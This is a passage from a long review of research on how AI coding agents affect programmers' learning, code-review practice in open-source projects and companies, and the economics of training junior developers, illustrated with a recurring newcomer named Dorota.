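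The agent users finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts from it. The agent users did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). They did worse on three of the four kinds of question, the exception being questions about how the game would behave if somebody changed a piece of the code. Those questions are probably the closest to a reviewer's work, so the result is mildly encouraging, though a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

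All the students then had 20 minutes to add three features using the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked, the former agent users did worse. This adjusted result is less reliable than the randomized comparison, because the tool students first used had affected how well that version worked.

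A maintainer who saw only that first version would have struggled to tell strong students from weak ones. Among the agent users, those who had done badly on a background quiz submitted code about as accurate as everybody else's. The difference showed up only when the students had to answer questions about the code.

Careful checking may have helped. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let changes through just by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. But the careful students also had stronger backgrounds, and even they scored below the average chatbot user. Students preferred the agent (one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all"), even though they knew they understood its code less well.

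### Remembering code and finding its faults

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested what students remembered two days after solving programming problems. They gave 55 computer science students three short problems to solve in C, a language in which most had no more than a year of experience. One group had ChatGPT and the other had Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the Google group 69%.

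The order reversed when the groups answered ten questions about the work straight afterwards. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with, rather than forgotten faster.

The ChatGPT users spent about 16 minutes on the problems and the others about 24, which may explain some of the difference. Part of the quiz also tested memory of particular lines. After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others. A reviewer doesn't need to recite code, so recall matters less than being able to tell when code is wrong.

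*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested that more directly with 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one piece of Java code by hand and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece and asked the participants to find them.

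| Code the participants searched | Faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Code they wrote by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Code they produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Code they had never seen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming, and searching for faults afterward took only 30 seconds longer. On tasks this small, that's worthwhile if missing a few more faults doesn't matter much. Participants who used more of the chatbot's code, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault.

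Much of the advantage of writing by hand came from memory. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the chatbot code. Reviewers usually can't do this because the code is new to them. The experiment doesn't show whether people who write more code by hand get better at finding faults in code they've never seen. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions are better evidence on that point, because everyone got the same questions and nobody could rely on having written the code.

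Other experiments with programmers found little or no loss. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference between comprehension with AI and without it. Bergh and colleagues cite an early experiment with people learning Python, in which AI improved their coding without significantly changing what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

### Giving up sooner

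Dorota had to rewrite her first fix after three critical comments, and many newcomers give up at that point. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes people quicker to give up. Its three experiments, with 1,222 people, used fractions and reading comprehension instead of programming.

In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

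Those figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with the assistant could pass that test by copying answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap narrowed. The AI group solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for the group without AI. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

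Most of the loss was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the screening problems, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions to begin with. They could still have been less interested, since nobody's pay depended on correct answers.

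The test also came minutes after the assistant became unavailable, so some of the skipping may have been due to irritation. A newcomer deciding whether to answer a maintainer's comments has usually had longer to calm down and has more reason to care about the result.

### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. Students in randomly chosen sessions could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the rest could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a supervised, in-person test without AI.

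Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That is a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.27 in the version that Contractor and Reyes published in July. A week later the students took a second test without AI, and the gain was 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations. This gain is less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. But the AI group also wrote better essays that day, again without AI.

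Some students cheated on the first test, and those with access to AI did so more often. When the researchers left out everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the immediate gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. On the test a week later, nobody was caught cheating or admitted to it, so that result doesn't have this problem.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning, which averaged a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. So it would be wrong to treat the losses in the programming experiments as typical of all learning with AI.

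### Why the results differ

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Researchers can choose which tool people get, but that doesn't determine how much of the thinking people still do themselves. An experiment may therefore find a gain in skill if most people ask the tool for explanations, and a loss if most ask for answers.

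The experiments roughly fit this pattern. Only 9% of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes' experiment mainly had AI do the work for them, and 61% mainly worked with it, often by asking it to explain things. In Shen and Tamkin's table, half the people relied on the chatbot for coding or debugging. In Liu's second experiment, 61% mainly wanted answers. But these percentages come from different tasks and definitions, and in every case people chose how to use the tool.

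Better evidence comes from a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes. It randomly varied the kind of help that about 1,000 high-school students got while practising maths. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Those with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice, and the researchers found no clear loss in the exam.

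The subject of the test also matters. With AI, Contractor and Reyes' students spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they were tested on the topic they had read about. In the programming experiments, the chatbot or agent took over the writing and debugging that would have helped participants in the final test. An agent could free Dorota to read about the calendar standard, but she would have to know that she needed to.

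In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles, and some could give up part of a point to have a simulated AI reveal part of the answer. People improved more if they spent a larger share of the time working alone before asking for help. After accounting for that, the number of requests made no clear difference. The researchers also randomly varied the size of the point deduction. People with a small deduction seemed to improve less than people who had no help available, but the evidence for that was weak.

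Fan also distinguishes the skill people already have, which economists might call a stock, from the formation of new skill. A maintainer with ten years' experience who gives the calendar fix to an agent already knows about the standard, but Dorota may never learn about it if she does the same. Both produce the same pull request, and a record of their agent use shows only that the job got done. Fan uses the term "stock–formation gap" for this problem in data on AI use, which cover millions of conversations, mostly by skilled people doing work, but don't measure whether anybody is becoming more skilled. GitHub's counts of agentic pull requests have the same limitation.

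Experienced people can also lose skill. In a medical example cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), after hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. A similar decline among maintainers would affect projects' current reviewers, whereas newcomers' failure to develop skill would affect the supply of skilled reviewers years from now. The experiments with programmers mostly concern newly learned material, and the steady gap that Bergh and colleagues found over two days seems to reflect knowledge that participants never gained.

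Fan doesn't claim that AI has already made whole populations less skilled, and says that existing data can't settle the question. Fan also selected the review's studies by following citations and running targeted searches, and so may have missed results that don't fit.

### Beyond the first week

Dorota took two years to become a reviewer. None of the experiments followed anyone for that long, and the few that lasted more than a week were mostly about other topics.

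*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI tools before 78 others. While only the first group had access, it scored about 2.6 points higher on homework. On the next midterm exam, without AI, the two groups averaged 70.0 and 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment that Fan describes, 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

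Yao also summarises a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had drafted with AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If the same happens to newcomers in open source, a few may become excellent reviewers while many never become reviewers, and an average could hide this.

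Over longer periods, test results also depend on whether anyone supervises the test. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares maths problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention of the AI-solvable material declined in supervised tests relative to the rest. In unsupervised tests it rose, and the odds of a correct answer ended up 85% higher, probably because students were using AI during the tests. Newcomers can also use AI to write pull requests, so their merge rate could improve while their understanding gets worse.

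Yao's own study is about programming and covers the longest period, from 2018 to 2025. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error. Ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain.

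Yao found no significant link among users who had also qualified for one of two elite contests that ban AI and supervise their finals. In the university team contest, people who had started using Codeforces in the AI era tended to score higher if their practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yao suggests that the contests' AI-free qualifying rounds had filtered out people who used AI to avoid practising, leaving those who used it to support their practice.

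A simpler explanation for the contest result is that people who are getting better at programming will solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI, and will probably do better in contests too. Yao partly addresses this by showing that the link was weaker among people who had joined before AI tools appeared. But the change in practice didn't closely match the release dates of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so something else may also have contributed to the pattern. The contests also reward solving short problems under time pressure, and competitors never have to judge a stranger's code.

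## Whether reviewing agent-written code trains reviewers

The most hopeful reply to the erosion argument is that if agents write most of the code, people will spend their time reviewing it and will learn to review that way. Instead of writing the calendar fix herself, Dorota could check an agent's version, then another agent's fix, and might see more code in six months than she otherwise would in two years.

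Before coding agents, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), review kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, and teams learned how their systems fitted together by reading each other's changes. Nobody planned this arrangement, and it depended on code being slow to write. Agents now write code quickly, but people read no faster than before. Osmani is still optimistic. He considers review the most valuable skill in software now, and he has agents sort the incoming pull requests on his own open-source projects. But people may not acquire that skill if they have far more code to review than they can read properly.

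### How shallow review could weaken reviewers

Agarwal and colleagues used practitioners' writing to build a theory of how agents change code review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and took a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fitted together. The resulting theory has 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them.

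Some of those relationships form a loop that would defeat the hopeful reply:

1. Agents produce code faster than people can review it, so each reviewer has more to get through.
2. Reviewers with more to get through read each change less closely. They also tire of the work, which makes them less thorough still. Agents' code encourages this because it tends to look tidy even when it's wrong.
3. People who read less closely learn less from reviewing, and they don't build up the knowledge of the project that they would need for the next review.
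4. Meanwhile they write less code themselves and get shallower reviews of what they do write. Their programming skill suffers, and their reviewing skill depends on it.
5. Weaker reviewers take longer over each change or miss more of its faults. The same amount of code is now a heavier load for them, which leads back to step 2.

Suppose Dorota, now a maintainer, used to get three pull requests a weekend and checked each one against the calendar standard. Agents now send her thirty. She checks that the tests pass and the code looks sensible, but she no longer opens the standard. After a year and hundreds of approvals, she can't judge a change to repeating events any better than she could before.

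### How reviewing could make people better

Under the theory, reviewers can also improve. Some practitioners report that reading agents' code carefully has taught them to spot subtle bugs, which is the reverse of step 3. People who distrust the code read it more closely and catch more bugs, although they take longer. Seeing an agent give different answers to the same request can increase a reviewer's distrust. So a wary reviewer with enough time could improve by reviewing the same kind of code that makes an overloaded colleague worse.

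In the theory, AI help also raises a reviewer's skill by handling routine checks. But "skill" here means finding more faults in the same time, as a reviewer might with any better tool. Reviewers may not find any more faults without the tool, and they may not notice when it's wrong. In the experiments on learning to program, people often produced better work with AI but understood it less.

Students are more positive. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) describes a course where an AI reviewer commented on students' code. The students mostly wrote that it supported their thinking instead of replacing it, and 80% of those surveyed credited it with an improvement. These opinions are encouraging, but they aren't a good guide to how well the students would review code alone.

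Agarwal and colleagues describe their theory as proposed, not validated. It is based on what people say about review. Those who write about it online include many early adopters and companies with something to sell, and some of the documents may themselves be AI-written. A claim that appears in hundreds of them could still be false. The theory also includes no estimates of how strong each relationship is, so nobody can use it to predict whether the loop or the routes to improvement would have the greater effect.

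### Who looks at agents' code

Before building the theory, the same researchers measured how 2,860 public GitHub projects reviewed agentic pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had dropped to roughly 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for pull requests that people wrote. The hopeful reply depends on people at least looking at most of what agents produced, and by then they were.

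They often looked alone, though. This table averages each project's percentages over the whole period, so the top row is higher than the most recent figures.

| Who examined the merged pull request | Agentic | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

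If the person who invoked the agent counts as the author, someone other than the author looked at 25.4% of agentic pull requests, compared with 48.0% of other pull requests. If the agent counts as the author, the person who invoked it is an independent reviewer, and the agentic figure rises to 65.5%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both interpretations defensible.

The first reading matters more for training. People who check their own agent's work get practice, but nobody tells them what they missed. Dorota was satisfied with her one-hour guess until a maintainer objected, and she would probably have accepted a one-hour guess from an agent too.

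Newcomers may not get much practice reviewing agent-written code. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* found that, most commonly, one person oversaw the agent alone. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors took part in any agentic pull request, partly because the typical project had so few such pull requests. But Cynthia and colleagues found that the person who gave the agent its task usually merged the result as well, so much of the practice went to people who could already approve changes.

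Projects also seem to decide which agent-written changes need human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes got no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping low-risk changes is a sensible way to save time, but those are also the changes on which a beginner could most safely practise reviewing.

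### How closely people read it

A reviewer can look at every pull request and still learn little from them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agentic pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their average number of comments fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

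Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were becoming complacent. The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But agents were improving in those months, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code. Approving more of it and commenting less would be reasonable if it contained fewer faults. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that approvals were more closely related to a reviewer's experience with agents than to the date. That helps only a little, because each reviewer's experience also grew over time.

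A follow-up makes complacency look less likely. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined the wording of about 10,000 comments by the same reviewers. The comments referred to specific code and asked for changes about as often as before, and their average length barely changed from 17.6 words. If the reviewers had stopped paying attention, their comments should have become vaguer. They commented less often, but they seem to have taken as much care with each comment.

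Agarwal and colleagues present their trend, which suggests that oversight is growing, as the opposite of the one Yu, Jia and colleagues found, which suggests that it's weakening. Both could be right, because Agarwal's figures measure whether anybody reviewed a pull request, while Yu's measure how much regular reviewers wrote about the ones they reviewed. A project that starts reviewing nearly all of its agentic pull requests without adding reviewers could easily produce both trends. The study periods also barely overlap, because Yu's data stop in July 2025, before most of the rise in coverage. Somebody would have to follow both measures in the same projects to find out whether the two trends occur together.

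Counting comments is also a crude way to measure attention. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. Their overall approach stayed similar, but 12 participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and more untidy code, while those who trusted it less expected the reverse. One test manager paid little attention to the labelled code unless there was time to spare. People practise finding only the faults they look for, so a reviewer who assumes that an agent's logic is sound will get little practice at checking logic.

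The trend towards silent approval may extend beyond agents' code. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) reports that 62% of all approvals in 261 repositories came without a word, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same repositories in 2022. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the changes they approve, so it benefits if people worry about silent approvals. Some reviewers who approve silently have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

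### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

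| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

These reviewers had about twice as much code to review, but probably not twice as much practice. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Perhaps they read the extra changes carefully and found nothing to mention. More likely, they had time for about three thorough reviews a month and got through the rest quickly.

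Developers lost less human feedback than the table suggests, because the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. At the percentages in the table, a developer would have received human comments on about eight pull requests a month before and nine afterwards, though those nine were a much smaller share of their work.

Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company was right to save its reviewers' attention, although these measures wouldn't include faults that nobody had found yet. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically, so management's choices explain part of the fall in human review. Since the company was unusually keen on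 AI and put no limit on spending, its reviewers probably had a larger increase in code to review than most.

### What AI reviewers leave for people

An AI reviewer could break the loop at the start by reducing how much people have to check. GitHub's Copilot can comment on a pull request and leave the decision to a maintainer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare 689 maintainers who began using Copilot as a reviewer with 1,902 who didn't.

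The maintainers with Copilot reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were simple programs that do routine jobs such as updating dependencies, so the rise provides little evidence about coding agents.

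On this evidence, AI review doesn't reduce maintainers' work. The extra comments might reflect more careful human reading, or Copilot might have written some of them. Maintainers chose when to start using Copilot, and some may have started because they expected more work. If newcomers accounted for much of the later fall in people's pull requests, that would threaten the supply of future reviewers, but the researchers didn't count newcomers separately.

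Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) heard a similar account from developers at a large software company. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Those who used AI for reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

Of the 322 people who answered questions about changes in their review work, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because they could leave minor faults to the AI and concentrate on what it judges less well. But 50% agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed.

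That last answer counts directly against the hopeful reply, but it isn't decisive. The typical survey respondent had ten years' experience and may have had less left to learn than Dorota. Learning new ways to write code is also different from learning to judge it. The most useful thing Dorota learned from review was a fact about the calendar standard, not a new way to write code.

The shift towards design may be harder on beginners than on the people who answered the survey. Experts would be glad to skip the simpler review tasks, but beginners need them to start with. After her fix, the first useful comment Dorota could make on a stranger's pull request was that it needed a test. An AI reviewer can point that out within minutes, and it may also notice that the code duplicates an existing function. That would leave her the question about the calendar standard, the hardest of the three points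 her own reviewer raised.

### Merged code that nobody quite understands

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team has merged and the code its members understand. Agarwal and colleagues trace it partly to shallow review. Agents' code can also be hard to understand because nobody had a reason for writing it that way. If Dorota had submitted her one-hour guess, a maintainer could have asked her why she chose an hour. An agent can explain its code when asked, but the explanation may not match how it arrived at the code.

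The debt matters for training because people judge a new change partly by what they know about the existing code. According to the theory, it can build up even when reviewers pay close attention, because people who concentrate on intent and architecture may still lose track of what individual lines do. The shift that Newman and colleagues describe could therefore use reviewers' time well now but leave them less able to review later.

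The closest thing to a measurement is the LeadDev survey in which many engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck. According to Kerner, 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

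The survey's sponsor, the AI review company CodeRabbit, benefits if people seem unable to keep up. Without a similar survey from before agents, it's also hard to know how bad these answers are. Few reviewers ever understood every detail of a colleague's change, but the colleague usually did, and the team could ask them. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. If a person doesn't also read that code closely, there may be nobody on the team who understands it.

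Some of this debt is harmless, because plenty of code works and never needs changing. A team can also clear it by reading the code later. But suppose that six months after an agent fixed the crash, a user asks Dorota's project to support all-day events. Before adding them, somebody must work out why the program gives some events no duration and whether other programs depend on that, which the team could have learned during the review.

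### Learning to review without writing code

Some practitioners think a person can learn to review mainly by reviewing. Supporters of deleting Bitcoin Core's beginner label wanted newcomers to start by reviewing. Lave and Wenger's tailors learned in a similar order, handling many finished clothes before they cut any cloth. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose over the first year. Those reviewers were presumably also writing code, so the study doesn't show how much they learned from reviewing alone.

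Reviewing agents' code does let reviewers use their wider knowledge of a project. Farrag checked 92,042 comments people left on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher because the method misses many such comments. The share was not clearly different for people's pull requests. One of the three comments Dorota received pointed her to an existing function that handled missing times. But a reviewer has to know about a function before pointing to it, and many people learn what a project contains by working on it.

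Other practitioners think people have to learn to write code before they can review it. One of the documents in Agarwal's collection includes the question "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Farrag also cites a 2016 study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, who found a strong link between defects in released software and the share of reviewers without expertise in the part they had reviewed. Difficult code might cause both problems, if it breaks more often and few people know it well. But the link fits Shen and Tamkin's suggestion that programmers learn to find bugs by running into their own errors.

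The best argument for writing code is that programmers find out quickly when they're wrong, because the program crashes, a test fails or a reviewer objects. A reviewer who approves a mistake may never hear about it. If Dorota approves an agent's one-hour guess, two other programs will receive wrong data without anyone noticing. She will count that review as a success, and if somebody traces the fault a year later, they may fix it without telling her.

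A more experienced person could correct a new reviewer by reviewing the same change and comparing notes with her. She might then learn to review with much less coding than people used to do, but this would take up maintainers' time, which agents have already made scarce. Reading many pull requests alone is a poor substitute because nobody corrects her.

Few people will have to choose between only writing code and only reviewing it. Someone who writes a tenth as much code as programmers used to might still make enough mistakes to learn from. Nobody knows how much writing is enough, because no study has measured reviewers' skill over several years. A study by He and colleagues had 28 months of data on what reviewers did, but the data couldn't show how often the reviewers were right.

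Researchers could test this by asking the same people once a year to find planted faults in unfamiliar code, and comparing those who mostly write code with those who mostly review it. Some of the faults should resemble the one-hour guess, which no automatic test caught.

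## Who pays to train junior programmers in companies

Volunteer maintainers rarely have time to compare notes with a new reviewer, but an employer can pay somebody to do it. Many programmers learn to review at work, and some of them later use that skill in open source. If companies trained more juniors while open source trained fewer, the total number of reviewers might not fall. Recent figures suggest that companies are hiring fewer juniors, although economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

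### How routine work paid for training

A software company pays a junior programmer a salary from the first day, and a senior programmer spends hours correcting her code. In return, the company gets small fixes, tests and simple scripts. It can't count on recovering its costs later, because a rival can hire her away once she is good. The economist Gary Becker argued that this risk leads companies to underinvest in general skills, meaning those that are useful to other employers. Judging code is a very general skill, though knowing one company's systems isn't.

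Routine work lets a company earn back some of what it spends on training a junior programmer, who may later leave. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. A junior programmer's small fixes help pay for training in the same way. If an agent can make those fixes for a few dollars, the company still has to cover the junior's salary and the senior programmer's time, but it earns back much less before the junior can leave.

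Garicano also describes a "supervision threshold" that separates tasks AI can do with little oversight, such as writing a script to clean up data, from the tasks above it that need judgment, such as noticing a subtle security flaw in AI-written code. Reviewers have to work above the threshold, and juniors used to reach that level through paid work below it.

### When training is still worth the cost

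*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), written before AI could do much of a novice's work, models an expert training a novice who has no money and can only offer work in exchange. The novice can leave at any time with whatever they have learned, so the expert has to hold some knowledge back until the end. The expert also has to teach some of it earlier, because the novice can't produce anything without it.

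The expert does best by first training the novice for free until the novice can produce 1/e (about 37%) of a fully trained person's output. The novice then works in exchange for the rest of the knowledge. In *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, an earlier version of the paper, the value of the novice's knowledge grows during this working period at the discount rate, *r*, which measures how much less people value money they will receive later.

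A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Let *y* be a fully trained person's yearly output and *T* the length of training in years. The novice starts at an output of *y × e^(−rT)*, so longer training goes with a smaller free start. If the expert keeps everything the novice produces during training, its value at the outset is:

*expert's return = T × y × e^(−rT)*

This is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, and the novice then starts at *y/e*. At a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years.

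Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, then add AI to the model. AI raises the floor, which is the least a novice must be able to do to be more useful than AI. It may also raise the ceiling, which is the output of a fully trained person with AI's help. The outcome depends on the ratio between them:

*R = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who can just beat AI*

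If *R* is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI and takes just as long. If *R* is below *e*, the expert has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then make training unprofitable.

This example uses an invented figure of $200,000 a year for the value of a trained programmer's work, and a discount rate *r* of 20%. If the novice's knowledge still grows at the discount rate but from a higher starting point, training takes ln(*R*)/*r* years when *R* is below *e*.

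| Situation | Fully trained output | Output needed to beat AI | R | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a little of the juniors' work | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 5 years |
| AI does much more of it | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 years |
| AI does nearly all of it | $200,000 | $160,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years |
| AI does much more of it, but also doubles experts' output | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4 | 5 years |

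In the top row, the novice would start at about $74,000 anyway, so AI makes no difference. In the bottom row, AI makes training more worthwhile, because the training lasts as long as before but the novice produces twice as much.

The 1.1 years in the third row depends on somebody first training Dorota, for free, until she can produce $160,000 worth of output. If her employer did this, it would have only about a year to recover the cost. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that universities could provide more of this initial training by teaching students enough to be worth more than AI on their first day of work.

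He also says that a company could estimate the ratio by comparing what its best-trained people produce using AI with what AI produces alone. This comparison would be hard to make for reviewers, because much of their value comes from the failures they prevent. A company that counted only finished code would underestimate the ceiling and might stop training people too early.

### Which experts juniors learn from

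Training can suffer even if every junior still has a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each person is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. The best experts each train several novices, so skill rises from one generation to the next.

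Each project involves an amount of routine work *N*, and machines do *I* of it, so an expert running a project employs *N − I* novices. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of:

*(N − I)^θ*

Here *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptional experts are more common. If machines take over a further amount of work, *Δ*, the growth factor falls to *(N − I − Δ)^θ*. The best experts employ fewer novices. The remaining novices work with weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to teach.

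Output still rises at first, because the machines are better than novices at the work they take over. After *t* periods, output with the extra automation, divided by what it would otherwise have been, is:

*(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θ(t + 1) − 1)*

Here *m/h* is the productivity of machines relative to novices. In Ide's example, *N − I* = 1.7, *Δ* = 0.5, *θ* = 0.5 and machines are twice as productive as novices. Compared with what it would otherwise have been, output is 68% higher immediately, about the same after three periods, and 16% lower after four. The discount factor suggests periods of about ten years, so the gain takes roughly 30 years to disappear. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what AI will do.

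Novices can't prevent this by paying the best experts to take them on, because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. The most they can offer is to work for free, and AI reduces how much that work is worth to an expert.

Automation can also improve training in this model if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. The number of novices per expert becomes *(N − I)/M*, where *M* is the expert time each project needs. Growth speeds up if automation cuts *M* by a larger percentage than it cuts *N − I*. New kinds of work for novices also help, and automating work that taught them nothing doesn't harm training.

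For programmers, much depends on whether agents save senior people's time. So far they don't seem to save much, since people at the companies Chen and Stratton studied spent more of their time on review.

Ide assumes that novices learn from only one expert, which fits programming less well than banking or law. Dorota can read the review discussions of excellent maintainers she has never met, and a few of them may correct her work. Open source could therefore make up for a weak mentor at her company, as long as those maintainers still have time for her.

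### How many young programmers companies hire

The latest hiring evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed group of American firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

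They found no sign of widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in those other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

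The gap is widening. On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The 16% decline they reported in November 2025 was adjusted for events at each firm, so comparing it with the 19% gives the wrong idea of how fast the gap is growing. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them losing or leaving their jobs.

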